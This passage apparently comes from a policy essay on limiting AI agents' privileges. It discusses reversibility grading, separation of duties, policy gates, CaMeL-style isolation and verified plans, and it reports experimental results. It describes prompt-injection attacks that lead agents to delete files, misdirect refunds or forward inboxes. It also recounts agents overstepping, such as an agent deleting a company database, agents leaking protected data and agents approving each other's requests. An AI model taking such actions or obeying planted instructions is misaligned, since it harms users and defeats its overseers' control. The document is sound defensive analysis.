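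Limits must also apply to work that one agent hands to another. In *Concordat* (2026), a framework for programming agents, the first agent transfers part of its own budget to the second, so the two can't spend the same money. In an early version, an agent could increase its own budget by transferring a negative amount. The developers fixed this, but an inspector should test that the budget counter works as well as check that it exists.

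Actions that are harmless on their own can also be risky in combination. An agent that both looks up orders and fetches web pages may carry customer data to an outside site. Waghmare and Sufi used recorded test runs to check which actions various policies would have held for approval. A policy that held changes but let all reading pass would have stopped 18 of 29 actions linked to attacks. A policy that also held contact with unapproved outside sites once the agent had read data would have stopped all 29. The sample is small and comes from a single older model, and the whole improvement depends on treating a web visit as a possible leak. Still, the result is a good reason for the retailer to reconsider its "free" look-ups if it adds a web browser to the ten tools.

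*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) treats the problem of combinations as a calculation. Least privilege covers what one identity can access, while least autonomy also covers what an agent could cause through other agents it can influence, for example by writing to a queue that they read.

Parisel arranges a company's resources in a tree, with the whole company at depth zero, and calculates the distance between two permissions as F × 2^−(2D+1). D is the depth of the smallest unit that contains the resources both permissions cover, and F is a factor between 1 and 2 that rises with sensitivity. In Parisel's example, one agent can change audit evidence and read legal files. Only the company as a whole contains both, so D is 0, and with F at 1.75 the distance is 0.875. This exceeds the example's maximum of 0.5, so the agent fails, although each permission might look reasonable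 on its own.

Parisel's distance cannot sort the retailer's tools by consequence. The distance between reading a record and deleting it is zero because both actions concern the same resource, and the model leaves out financial loss, as Parisel acknowledges. The distance is useful after grading, for finding permissions that should not belong to the same agent.

*Minimal Oversight* (2026) formalizes least privilege in another way, by calculating the minimum oversight needed to reach a required quality. It assumes that failures at different points are independent, which would be false if a single planted instruction misled several agents.

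### Lists of permitted and forbidden actions

A deployer can list permitted actions and refuse everything else, or list forbidden actions and allow everything else. The choice matters most for actions that nobody anticipated. PocketOS's written rule did not cover the deletion its agent carried out, but an enforced list of permitted actions would have blocked the deletion even if nobody had foreseen it. Waghmare and Sufi similarly class any tool that nobody has graded as irreversible.

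Lists of permitted actions can fail too. The six agencies warn that an incomplete or outdated list may let an agent exceed its intended access. An entry may also permit more than it seems to. A database query that begins with SELECT normally reads data, but Waghmare and Sufi point out that it can call functions that do other things.

A fixed list also works poorly when tasks change. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) argues that "useful agents need authority that can change", and that controls should apply to the consequential changes. The retailer could let its agent add another read-only tool with little review but require a manager's approval before it adds one that moves money.

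The agencies recommend listing both prohibited and permitted actions, and binding rules could use both lists. A regulator could name a few actions that no agent should take and require each deployer to keep its own list of permitted actions, because no regulation can name every action that every company's agent should be able to take.

### Making sure that an action is reversible

The retailer lets its agent add notes freely because it assumes staff can restore the old text. Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for exact restoration: someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, whoever took the action must be able to restore that state alone, and no outsider may have seen the change or acted on it. A mistaken price fails the third condition once a customer buys at that price.

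Backups help with the first condition only if they survive the agent's mistakes. The retailer should keep them in a separate account, using a credential the agent doesn't have. But then a person has to restore the data, which makes the action hard to recover by Waghmare and Sufi's definitions. The retailer could give the agent read-only access to the backups, but this would expose old customer data to it. For deletions, it is safer to give the agent no access and accept the stricter grade.

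The backup must also exist before the agent acts. PocketOS had its own backup, but it was three months old. In Waghmare and Sufi's scheme, a deployer that relies on a saved copy must confirm the copy before each action. If it doesn't, the action goes back to its stricter class. When they made the copy unavailable in tests, the agent's edit did not go ahead.

Restoring a backup can also do damage. In all eight of Waghmare and Sufi's file tests where someone else had added work after the agent's edit, restoring the saved version erased both. A method that compared the versions kept the later work when the two edits were in separate paragraphs, and left the file unchanged for a person to resolve when they were on the same line. If the retailer restored yesterday's order database, it would lose today's orders, so restoration belongs among the actions that need approval. A delay before deletion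 takes effect, like the 48 hours Railway now allows, avoids much of this problem because nothing has to be restored.

### Objections from context and from value

The same action can be trivial in one situation and very damaging in another. Restarting a server matters little at four in the morning but a great deal during a sale. Even closing a browser tab can't be given one grade for every case, because Waghmare and Sufi found that its effect depends on the browser and the type of text editor. When they reopened a closed tab, Chromium and Firefox restored unsaved text in a simple text box but Safari did not, and all three lost text in a richer editor.

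People also disagree about grades. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the tools, Sufi's ratings matched the draft grades for only 75 and were stricter for 67. Sufi had mostly approved AI suggestions in batches, so the comparison doesn't measure how accurate either set of grades is. But it suggests that two inspectors could read the same definitions and put the same action in different classes.

The retailer can deal with part of this by writing conditions that software can check into the class. It might allow restarts without approval between two and five in the morning if a second server is running, and require approval otherwise. If the software can't check a condition, the stricter class should apply. Letting the agent judge the context would be more flexible, but then anyone who manipulated the agent could change the class. A deployer should record its reason for each classification, so that an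 inspector can at least see where a disagreement comes from.

The advice to use agents only for low-risk tasks faces a different objection, that it would rule out the most valuable work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that, in a sample of almost a million tool calls, only 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible and 80 per cent came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard. These figures might suggest that a low-risk rule would restrict very little.

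The share of tasks that include an irreversible action could, however, be higher than the share of calls. If every call had an independent 0.8 per cent chance of being irreversible, a task of 100 calls would have a 55 per cent chance of including at least one such action. The true figure could be much lower because real calls are not independent, but Anthropic could not calculate it because it looked at each call in isolation. The ratings were also made by its own model, Claude, with little information about what customers' systems did next. The riskier groups of calls included fixing live web applications and retrieving patients' medical records, which a company or a hospital would understandably want help with.

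The agencies intend their restriction to apply until security practices and standards mature. By July 2026 the Australian agency's emphasis had shifted a little. ASD (2026) called agents a potential "force multiplier" for cyber defenders and advised organisations to begin with lower-risk uses before expanding an agent's autonomy. That is a sensible starting point, but a law permanently limiting agents to those uses would be too broad, because it would prohibit work that an agent could do safely with a person's approval.

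Approval takes time, though. In the recorded runs that Waghmare and Sufi studied, 770 harmless tasks succeeded. Under their default policy, only 119 of those would have finished without pausing for approval. That count did not include any pre-approved budgets, so a limit like the retailer's for small refunds would avoid some of the pauses.

### Whether to ban fully autonomous agents

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) would ban a whole type of agent instead of particular actions. It describes five levels of autonomy. At the first, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second, the model chooses between branches of the program. At the third, it picks a tool and its inputs, and at the fourth, it decides which steps to take and when to stop. At the fifth, it writes and runs new code.

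They argue that risk grows at each level because people hand over more control. Up to the fourth level, developers decide what code the agent can use, so they can, for example, block it from contacting outsiders. An agent that writes its own code may open gaps that no developer foresaw. Their example of what a human check can prevent is from 1980, when American computers falsely reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles and people found the error by comparing separate warning systems.

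Their evidence comes from research literature, product descriptions, industry surveys and case studies, and they did not measure how much harm agents cause at each level. The missile alarm strongly supports requiring human approval before a catastrophic action, which is a narrower rule than a ban on developing the agents. They also find "no clear benefit" in full autonomy, although their own analysis says that agents become more helpful as autonomy rises, and that accurate ones become more efficient. They argue that humans should keep some control even if, as some people hope, autonomous systems help with problems such as hunger and climate change.

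Mitchell and colleagues object to systems that write and run code "beyond predefined constraints", and the scope of the ban depends on how those systems are defined. Coding agents routinely write and run code, and software engineering accounts for nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample. If a sealed test machine counts as a predefined constraint, many of these agents are outside the ban. If writing and running code is enough, as the description of the fifth level suggests, the ban would cover one of the most common uses of agents.

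For live systems, the argument supports a more limited rule. A tool that can run any command has too many possible actions to list, so nobody can sort them all into classes. The retailer could let its agent write and run code on a test copy, and have an engineer review the code before it runs on the live shop.

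## Dividing privileges between agents, tools and people

After the retailer has sorted its ten tools into classes, a single agent still reads customers' messages, decides how to respond and pays refunds. Anyone who manipulates that agent can do everything it can. To limit this risk, the deployer gives each agent its own identity and temporary credentials that cover only its task. It then splits reading, deciding and executing between components that cannot do one another's work.

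### Identity, scope and expiry

An agent's identity is the account under which other systems recognise it, and many agents don't have one of their own. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post by two specialists at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), observes that people commonly share their own logins with agents. If a support clerk called Maria did this, the retailer's records would attribute her agent's refunds to her, and the retailer couldn't lock the agent out without locking her out too. NIST wants each agent to have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the person or system that runs it.

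An agent's credentials should allow only what its task requires. Many companies connect software to a service with a fixed key, and NIST warns that such keys tend to give access to the whole service. Newer methods let software request narrower permissions. The retailer's agent could obtain a token that only allows it to refund one order, up to the order's price.

Expiry matters because credentials leak. NIST notes that people often leave them unprotected in configuration files and logs. If the token that PocketOS's agent found had expired once Crane was done with it, the agent could not have used it. Expiry does not prevent misuse of a credential that is still valid, though. Some systems also require anyone presenting a token to prove they hold a matching secret key, which makes many stolen tokens unusable.

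According to NIST, deployers can already issue narrow, short-lived tokens with existing standards. It is less clear what an agent's identity should consist of. NCCoE's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a concept paper from NIST's cybersecurity centre, left open whether an identity should be fixed or last only for a task, and whether to tie it to particular hardware or software. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops standards for logging in, told NIST in March that current AI practice frequently violates basic security principles. The foundation wants people to use its standards, but NIST makes much the same complaint. In September NIST (2026) finalised guidelines to help organisations protect tokens from attackers, and in October it set out general principles in Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026).

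### The confused deputy

Someone with low privileges can still get an agent to act for them, even if the agent has its own identity and a narrow, fresh credential. Security specialists call a highly privileged program used this way a confused deputy. For example, a customer of the retailer cannot issue refunds but can write to an agent that can, and might tell it to refund someone else's order to the customer's own card. If the agent complies, the payment system finds the agent's credential valid and pays. Every check passes because none of them covers on whose behalf the agent is acting.

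The same thing can happen when an attacker never messages the agent directly. *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (2025) gives an example in which a person asks an agent to summarise the news, and hidden text on a web page leads the agent to delete the person's files. The deletion relies on the agent's access to the computer, which the page's owner does not have.

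*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, treats prompt injection as a way of bypassing authorisation, not just as a weakness in models. It traces authority from the human user through the deployer, the main agent and any helper agents to the tool that carries out the action. It also traces where the text behind the action came from. For example, an agent needs permission to read an email inbox, but the messages inside may come from anyone, so a valid chain of authority is not enough if a stranger's email prompted the action.

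### Splitting the refund agent

The retailer can block the attack by dividing its agent into three components:

- The reader is a model that sees the customer's message and has no tools. It fills in a form with two fields: which of the customer's own orders the complaint concerns, chosen from a numbered list, and the reason, chosen from options such as "not delivered" and "damaged".
- The decider sees the form and the retailer's delivery records, but never the message. It chooses between a refund, a replacement and a referral to staff.
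- The executor is ordinary software that holds the only credential for refunds. It looks up the price and the original payment card itself, and holds any refund above $50 until a member of staff approves it.

If the same malicious message arrives, it may take over the reader completely, but the reader can only fill in the form. The other person's order is not on the list, and the form has no field for a payment card. At worst, the reader submits a false claim about one of the sender's own orders, which the sender could have done anyway by lying. The retailer still has to use its delivery records and refund limits to deal with dishonest customers, but those customers can no longer use the agent to act on other people's orders.

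This works only if the list of orders comes from the customer's login. If the reader identified the customer from the message, whoever wrote the message could claim to be someone else.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) states the general principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, it must be impossible for that text to trigger a consequential action. One of the paper's ten case studies is a furniture retailer's support agent. To protect other customers' orders, the paper suggests asking for the customer's own credentials before an action such as a return, or blocking access to anyone else's data for the whole session.

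The form makes the service less flexible, because some problems, such as a parcel swapped with a neighbour's, may not match any of its reasons. The reader can mark such a case as "other", and the retailer's software can pass the original message to a member of staff without showing it to the decider.

### Where the retailer can narrow privileges

Splitting an agent is one way to restrict what it can do. The retailer can set limits at five levels, and each leaves some risk for the others to cover.

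| Level | Example for the retailer | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Tools the agent can see | The decider has no web browser | A visible tool may do more than its name suggests |
| Calls it may make | One refund request for each order | The call may contain the wrong details |
| Inputs to a call | The price and card come from the order record | The record may be wrong |
| Data that come back | The reader gets item names but no addresses | The remaining data may still be private |
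| Work passed to another agent | A helper tracking one parcel can see only that parcel's record | Many small permissions may add up |

Hiding a tool is simple but crude, because an agent that needs the refund tool for one order would have it for every order. Limits on a tool's inputs are more precise. *PACE* (2026) describes Progent, a system that applies fixed rules to both the name of the tool and the inputs in the call. The retailer could use such a rule to allow refunds only for the order under discussion.

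Deployers may overlook limits on returned data, because reading seems harmless. But a component can't leak an address that it never received.

Surapani and colleagues argue that authority should only shrink when one agent passes work to another. A decider that may read one customer's orders could let a helper read one of those orders, but could never give it access to the whole table. NIST mentions a proposed standard, Transaction Tokens, that would carry the original authorisation along a chain of agents. According to Surapani and colleagues, the main unsolved problems include limiting the combined access of several helpers and enforcing permissions at each tool call.

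### An experiment with four roles

In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) tested such a division on an agent that runs commands on a computer. A planner drafts each action, and a policy gate checks it against 17 rules. An executor carries out only approved actions, and an auditor reviews the log. The agent can't alter the gate, its rules or the log.

Jing wrote 313 test cases, including 54 ordinary tasks, 74 openly dangerous actions and 122 attempts to disguise a dangerous action. The main results come from the 117 disguised attacks that could run. When the agent's commands ran directly, 115 of these attacks succeeded, or 98.3 per cent. A simple gate that checked the text of each command reduced the number to 51, and the full four-role system reduced it to 36. Adding a sandbox, in which the operating system restricts the files a program can change, reduced it to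 9, or 7.7 per cent.

The simple gate therefore stopped 64 attacks and the sandbox another 27, while everything Jing added between them stopped 15. A gate that checks proposals it did not make already separates duties, so the result supports the principle, but it gives less support to the more elaborate structure. Jing acknowledges that crediting the four roles with the sandbox's effect would overstate what they achieve.

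The agent completed all 54 ordinary tasks both with direct execution and with the four roles, but only 48 (88.9 per cent) after Jing added the sandbox. Jing traces the six failures to a mismatch between the gate, which allowed the agent to write in certain folders, and the sandbox, which did not. A deployer might recover some of those tasks by aligning the two, but loosening the sandbox to do so could also let more attacks through.

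The figures for the sandboxed version come from a simulation of the sandbox. When Jing ran attacks against the real sandbox, 5 of the 66 that could be assessed took effect, or 7.6 per cent. The match with the simulation is less reassuring than it looks, because none of the five were attacks that the simulation had predicted would succeed. One of them deleted a file outside the permitted area. The real sandbox still made a large difference. Without it, 45 of 88 attacks that it had refused or would have faced went from blocked to successful, and none went from successful to blocked.

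Jing also tested what happens after an approval. In an early version, someone could change a file after the gate had approved it, and the executor would run the changed version. In two of seven trials, this deleted a decoy file. Jing then tied each approval to the exact contents of the file, which raised the number of blocked attacks on approvals from 19 to 28 out of 31. Another early version accepted the same approval twice, so Jing made each approval valid for a single use.

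The tests exposed four such defects, none of which Jing had found by reviewing the design. One made the system refuse legitimate requests, so it looked stricter when part of it was broken. The log also lost almost 10 per cent of the records when two programs wrote to it at once, and 31 per cent with eight programs, until Jing made them take turns. An inspector who read only the design documents would probably have missed these problems.

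For comparison, Jing tested three models whose only restraint was an instruction to require approval before any dangerous action. Together they permitted 78.1 per cent of the dangerous actions. The scoring is strict, because Jing counts a request for approval as if it had been granted, in case an agent working alone approves itself. A model that asked first, as instructed, could therefore still count as a failure. But the models were also inconsistent. All five runs agreed in only 49 to 71 per cent of cases, depending on the model.

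The experiment covers one Windows computer, and each test starts with an action the agent has already proposed. It therefore can't show whether dividing roles would keep a stranger's text from influencing the proposal.

### Keeping untrusted text away from the planner

Other designs try to prevent that. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six, which differ in how much influence they give untrusted text. In the strictest, the model picks from a fixed list of actions and never receives the results. A more permissive design lets the model read results, but only after it has fixed its plan. If someone asks an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss, the plan is to read the calendar and email the boss. An instruction hidden in a calendar entry can't add a step or change the recipient, though it can still alter the text of the email.

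The dual-model pattern, which Simon Willison proposed in 2023, divides privileges between two models. A privileged model makes the plan and can use tools, while a quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. The software stores the quarantined model's answers in variables that the privileged model can't read. The privileged model can still tell the software to put a variable's contents into an email, for example.

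CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) adds checks on the contents of those variables. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, the privileged model turns the user's request into a short program before any model reads untrusted data. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the quarantined model when it needs to extract information from text. The interpreter labels every value with its source and checks the labels against fixed rules before each tool call.

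*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) gives an example in which the quarantined model extracts an email address from an untrusted message. The address keeps its "untrusted" label wherever the program uses it, so a rule can stop the program from sending anything to it. The retailer could use a similar rule to reject any payment card that came from a customer's message.

This protection depends on the planner reading only trusted text. *PACE* deals with systems whose planner also reads tool descriptions written by outsiders, who may be attackers. A deployer that lets its agent discover new tools by itself may be in this position, because the agent must read a tool's description before planning to use it.

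CaMeL is also slow. *ToolFence* (2026) found that it took significantly longer than defences that only filter text or add instructions. The model has to write a program and sometimes rewrite it after an error, and every piece of untrusted text can require another call to the quarantined model. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) tested CaMeL on its smaller set of tests but considered it impractical for the full set, which was several times larger. A retailer might accept the delay for refunds but not for every question about opening hours.

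Keeping the text from the planner entirely also rules out tasks in which the planner needs to know what the text says. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) describes a design in which the quarantined model can send its findings to the planner only as numbers, yes-or-no answers or choices from a fixed list, none of which can hold an instruction. The retailer's two-field form works the same way.

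The researchers built three agents with and without this protection and attacked them with planted instructions. In the protected versions, the shopping agent received two scores from 0 to 10 for each product review instead of its text, the scheduling agent received a list of possible meeting times instead of emails, and the bug-fixing agent received the type of bug and its likely location in the code instead of the bug report.

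| Agent | Tasks completed: unprotected | Tasks completed: protected | Successful attacks: unprotected | Successful attacks: protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Scheduling | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The first two agents performed as well with the protection as without it, because they needed only a few numbers or dates. The bug-fixing agent repaired 81 of 180 bugs with the protection, about a third fewer than the 123 it repaired without it. A bug report often explains in ordinary language what went wrong and when, and much of that does not fit into a form. Jacob and colleagues expect stronger models to cope better with the missing detail, but they did not test this. They also needed considerable trial and error to design the form for bugs.

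The zeros in the table mean that no agent followed a planted instruction. An attacker can still deceive an agent by causing the quarantined model to report a false number, and Jacob and colleagues do not claim to prevent this. Their shopping agent reduces the danger by using the median score, so one hostile review among many has little effect. The retailer can't use a median because each complaint comes from a single customer, so it needs to rely on its delivery records instead.

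### How the division breaks down

An agent that runs under an employee's account inherits all of that employee's permissions, as Kiro did at Amazon. NIST describes this as common for agents on people's own computers, because it is convenient. It can also undo the division of privileges between agents. If the retailer's reader and executor both run under Maria's account, a manipulated reader might be able to reach the refund system directly.

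The retailer has even less control over agents that its customers use. If a customer gives an agent their password, the retailer may not be able to tell the agent from the customer. NIST notes that work on separate credentials for such agents is at an early stage, and that people will keep sharing passwords unless the secure method is also easy.

Shared keys cause similar problems inside a company. If three components use one key, the payment system can't identify which one requested a refund, and the retailer can't cancel one component's access without stopping all three. A rule requiring separate roles should therefore also require separate credentials.

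Access also tends to grow. The retailer might let its agent change delivery addresses during the Christmas rush and forget to withdraw the permission in January. Expiry dates help only if someone has to justify each renewal, because automatic renewal would keep the unneeded permission in place. NIST warns that an agent with strictly limited access may still find forgotten credentials and use them to gain more. Limiting an agent's permissions therefore includes finding and cancelling old credentials that it could reach.

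Privileges are hardest to set when nobody can know in advance what a task will need. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) describes a test in which the core of an operating system allows an agent only the tools its task requires. Each list of tools came from the benchmark's own solution to the task, on the grounds that a careful person would grant the same ones. A deployer has no such solution to consult. Someone who asks an agent to find out why sales fell last week can't say beforehand which records it will need, because what it finds first may determine what it has to look up next.

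Fixing the plan early has a drawback. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues discuss an assistant that answers questions from a database. If the model never sees the results of its queries, text planted in the database can't influence it, but the model also can't notice when the results fail to answer the question. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on current kinds of model can offer reliable guarantees, and recommend building agents for particular applications. That approach suits refunds much better than open-ended investigation. For investigations, the retailer could give the agent broad access to read a copy of its data, but no ability to change anything or contact outsiders.

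Separate roles offer little protection if one agent can get another to approve its requests. Jing quotes an industry analysis that contrasts agents with people, who cannot approve their own requests: "Agents can, by routing through each other." Jing's experiment did not test agents that collude. Two models may also make the same mistake without colluding if both read the same planted text. The retailer can avoid this by having ordinary software or a member of staff approve requests, and by making sure that whoever approves a refund checks the order record instead of relying on the agent's account of it.

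## Enforcing the limits outside the model

Dividing the refund agent into three components helps only if something other than a model enforces the division. Writing "never refund more than $50 without approval" into the decider's instructions only makes a large refund less likely. A policy gate compares the amount with $50 and stops the call if it is higher, even if an attacker has persuaded the model to ignore the limit.

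Cursor, whose coding agent deleted PocketOS's database, makes the same distinction in *LLM Safety and Controls*, between controls that block an operation whatever the model proposes and "steering", which includes written rules. It calls those rules "suggestions, not guarantees".

Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026) measured how well written rules limit what agents do in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*. They ran agents built on four models in mock copies of Jira and ServiceNow, which companies use to track work and support requests. A trial failed if protected data reached the model, if an exact protected value appeared in its answer, or if a forbidden change was made. With minimal instructions, 63.3 per cent of trials failed. Six written rules on handling data reduced this to 57.6 per cent, and adding a gate reduced it to 0.2 per cent.

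The written rules mostly changed what the agents said in their answers. The share of answers containing exact protected values fell from 27.5 to 3.7 per cent, but the share of trials in which protected data reached the model fell only from 55.1 to 52.1 per cent. On one of the models, the researchers also had a second model review each answer. The failure rate was still 58.6 per cent, because the reviewer saw the answer only after the tools had run.

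### One refund at the gate

Suppose the decider asks for a refund on an order that cost $38. The gate first identifies the caller. Millstone and colleagues require this identity to come from the platform that runs the agent, not from the call itself, because otherwise an agent could claim to be one with wider limits. The gate then reads the order number and looks up the price and the customer. The retailer's rule might look like this:

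```
when someone calls refund(order):
    if caller is not the refund decider:           refuse
    if order belongs to another customer:          refuse
    if order already has a refund:                 refuse
    amount = price in the order record
    if amount > $50:                               hold
    if refunded_today + amount > $1,000:           hold
    refunded_today = refunded_today + amount
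    allow
for any call that no rule covers:                  refuse
```

If the day's refunds stand at $900, the gate allows this $38 refund and the total becomes $938. If they stood at $980, it would hold the refund, because the total would reach $1,018. The gate has to check the total and update it in a single step. Otherwise two $50 refunds that arrive together at $950 could both pass, and the total would be $1,050.

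When the gate allows a call, it can add the credential itself, as the design in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) does for some web requests. The agent then never has a credential it could use elsewhere. When the gate pauses a call, it stores the exact request and sends nothing until a person decides.

Designers disagree about what to tell the agent after a refusal. Progent, a gate developed mainly at Berkeley, gives the reason and suggests trying another tool, which helps an honest agent finish its task. The design by Millstone and colleagues reports only that the action failed, because an explanation could reveal the policy to an attacker.

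Either way, the decision log should record the full reason, along with the caller, the inputs, the rule that applied and the running total. The log must be stored where the agent can't write. In *What a Policy Gate Can and Cannot Know* (October 2026), a follow-up to the experiment with four roles, Jing kept the log in a folder that the test programs could change. In a run without the gate, one program erased all 47 entries written so far, and the monitoring software recorded that the program had done nothing. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) proposes logs that show whether anyone has altered them. Logs also reveal how employees work, so Millstone and colleagues recommend restricting access to them and keeping them only briefly. But investigators need older logs when they learn of an incident months later, as happened with the Medicare portal.

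### Conditions for a gate

Since the 1970s, computer scientists have used the term "reference monitor" for a component that checks access requests. Every request must pass through it, the programs it restricts must be unable to alter it, and it must be small enough for someone to check thoroughly.

The first condition is easy to break by accident. Progent can run as a separate program between an agent and its outside tools, so nobody has to change the agent's code, but the agent's built-in tools then bypass it. AWS similarly covers only the tool traffic that passes through its gateway. If the retailer's agent found a payment credential in a forgotten file and could connect to the payment company directly, it could issue a refund without going through the gate. The retailer therefore also has to block other outgoing connections. Removing a tool from the agent's list isn't enough if the tool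 still works when called.

To meet the second condition, *ActPlane* (2026) loads its main rules into the core of the operating system before the agent starts. The agent can add rules for itself but can't weaken the earlier ones. Cursor can prevent agents from changing the folder that contains a project's rules and settings, but only for enterprise customers who switch this protection on.

The third condition is the main reason for using ordinary software. AWS argues that a gate is practical at scale only if its policies are easier to reason about than the agent's behaviour. Even a small gate needs testing, though, and it may pass only because the tests are weak. Jing checked for this by putting 50 faults into the gate, one at a time, and rerunning the tests, which detected 46. Three of the four missed faults exposed gaps in the test cases. An inspector could ask a deployer to do the same.

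### Results from three gates

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) lets a language model write the rules for each task and uses ordinary software to enforce them. The software checks the rules that forbid a call before those that allow one, and blocks any call that no rule allows.

In their example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The list turns out to require reading recent emails and posting a summary on Slack, a messaging service, so the policy-writing model proposes adding those tools. Software compares the two policies and applies the new one automatically only if it allows no calls that the old one didn't. Any expansion needs approval. One of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. Even if this deceives the policy-writing model, adding the tool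 for sending email would be an expansion, and the approver could refuse it.

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes SEAGENT, which instead tracks which agents and tools have passed information to one another. People and a language model label each tool in advance, for example by how sensitive its actions are and whether its output could contain text written by outsiders. One rule blocks any moderately or highly sensitive change that follows from unfiltered outside text. Unlike Progent, SEAGENT allows an action that no rule covers.

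The gate built by Millstone and colleagues can also narrow a search before it reaches the database, then remove records or fields from the result before the model sees them.

| Gate | Failures without the gate | Failures with the gate | Legitimate work | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | 39.9% and 70.3% on two sets of attacks | 1.0% and 3.9% | Completion about the same | Not reported |
| SEAGENT | 39.1% on the first of those sets | 0% | Refused 0 to 5.1% of harmless tasks in a separate test | 3 to 6 milliseconds for checks; 1 to 4 seconds for its memory in one test |
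| Millstone and colleagues | 57.6% | 0.2% | Completion of requested tasks fell from 79.1% to 60.9% | Not measured |

The first two rows count successful attacks. The third also counts agents that broke a rule without being attacked, so its figures can't be compared with theirs.

Progent's 1.0 per cent attack success rate comes from tests that automatically approved every expansion, to imitate a careless user. Its guarantee against unapproved expansion therefore played no part, and the result mainly reflects how well the model wrote the policies. Without updates, the first policy reduced the rate to 2.5 per cent. A careful human reviewer reduced it to zero, and only 6 per cent of updates needed approval. Most of these tests used GPT-4o, a model from 2024. With Claude Sonnet 4, which resisted more attacks by itself, Progent reduced the rate from 6.8 to 0.5 per cent.

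Progent can't stop an attack that stays within the task's permissions. Shi and colleagues left out two test attacks that steered a travel agent towards a different but real hotel, because a gate that allows hotel bookings would allow those bookings too.

Ji and colleagues measured attacks and lost work on different tasks, so SEAGENT's zero doesn't show that it can stop attacks without blocking legitimate work. If the retailer's agent fetched complaints from an email inbox, SEAGENT's rule would block every refund, because each would be a sensitive change that followed from a stranger's text. The same problem appeared twice in the test of harmless tasks, when SEAGENT stopped an agent that had read Wikipedia from recording health data or booking an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted, but anyone can edit it, so an attacker could then use it to trigger the changes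 that the rule was meant to block.

Agents completed far less work with the third gate, but most of the tasks were designed so that a rule would apply. Agents completed 90 per cent of trials on the five tasks that the gate should have passed unchanged, 72 per cent on the 54 where it should have narrowed the request or the result, and none on the 12 where it should have refused or held the call. Five tasks are too few to show how often the gate would obstruct ordinary work. Without the gate, agents also broke a rule in many of the tasks they completed, and adding it raised the share completed both usefully and safely from 22.0 to 58.9 per cent. The researchers work for Redpanda Data, which runs a fuller version of the gate in production.

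Some information still leaked because agents could infer it from other clues. In four of the 1,065 trials with the full gate, the agent's answer contained a protected email address that the model had never received. It had worked out the address from a person's name and the company's usual format. Another agent searched on a hidden field and drew conclusions from the number of matches.

### What a command does not reveal

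A refund call contains nearly all the information the gate needs to evaluate it, but a command typed into a computer often doesn't. Jing's October measurements show what information these commands lack.

Jing moved the gate from the earlier Windows experiment to Linux. For each command, the gate receives the action, the objects involved and their location on disk, then allows the action, denies it or asks a person. Without the gate, 25 of 65 test programs had effects that it was meant to prevent. With the gate, none did, and all eight harmless programs ran. When Jing gave the same policy to AppArmor, an access control built into Linux, it failed to prevent eight of the 25 harmful effects. If AppArmor lets a program write in a folder, it can't also stop the program from destroying the folder's contents.

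The gate has three main blind spots:

- It judges each statement separately, so it can miss an earlier statement that changes the meaning of a later one.
- It can't always tell which program or file a bare name refers to.
- It covers only files, so it can't assess an action whose effect is elsewhere, such as a message sent over the network.

Jing also found that a cautious rule may hide a fault. One rule sent every action without a visible target to a person. When Jing relaxed it for commands that only display text, the gate began to permit a deletion whose target it had failed to recognise. An extra check fixed this. A deployer that loosens one rule should therefore rerun all its tests.

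Rules don't always carry over between systems. Windows ignores capitalization in the names of certain settings and Linux doesn't, so a rule that protected a folder on Windows protected something else when it was translated faithfully for Linux. This makes it hard to write one list of forbidden commands for every deployer.

The checks can also slow down with use. Jing's system verified each single-use approval by reading the whole record of earlier ones, which took 19 milliseconds with 10,000 entries and 218 milliseconds with 100,000. Jing expects keeping the record in memory to solve this, but has not tested it. The attack results come from a small set of programs, and one person wrote the gate, the rules and the test cases, so the tests may miss the same problems that the gate and rules do.

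### Proving that a plan is safe

A gate that checks one call at a time may allow the first three steps of a plan before the fourth shows that the plan is harmful. *Guardians of the Agents* (Meijer, 2025) proposes checking the whole plan before anything runs. The agent would have to supply a proof that its planned actions are safe, and simple software would check the proof. The programming language Java similarly has code verified before it runs. Checking a proof is easy even when finding one is hard, so nobody has to trust the agent.

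In Meijer's worked examples, the agent writes the plan in a restricted format, and existing verification software is used to prove that the plan follows the rules. A rule might forbid sending the contents of an inbox in an email to an outside address. The software traces the data through the plan and rejects the plan if it contains such a path, regardless of what led the model to include it.

The people who write the specifications then have to state exactly what counts as safe. Meijer imagines a user who asks an agent to delete two files, foo.txt and bar.txt. The obvious specification is that neither file exists afterwards:

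foo.txt ∉ files after ∧ bar.txt ∉ files after

An agent can satisfy this by deleting every text file on the computer, which makes for a shorter plan. The specification also needs a frame condition, a statement of what must stay the same. For every other file f:

f ∈ files after ⇔ f ∈ files before

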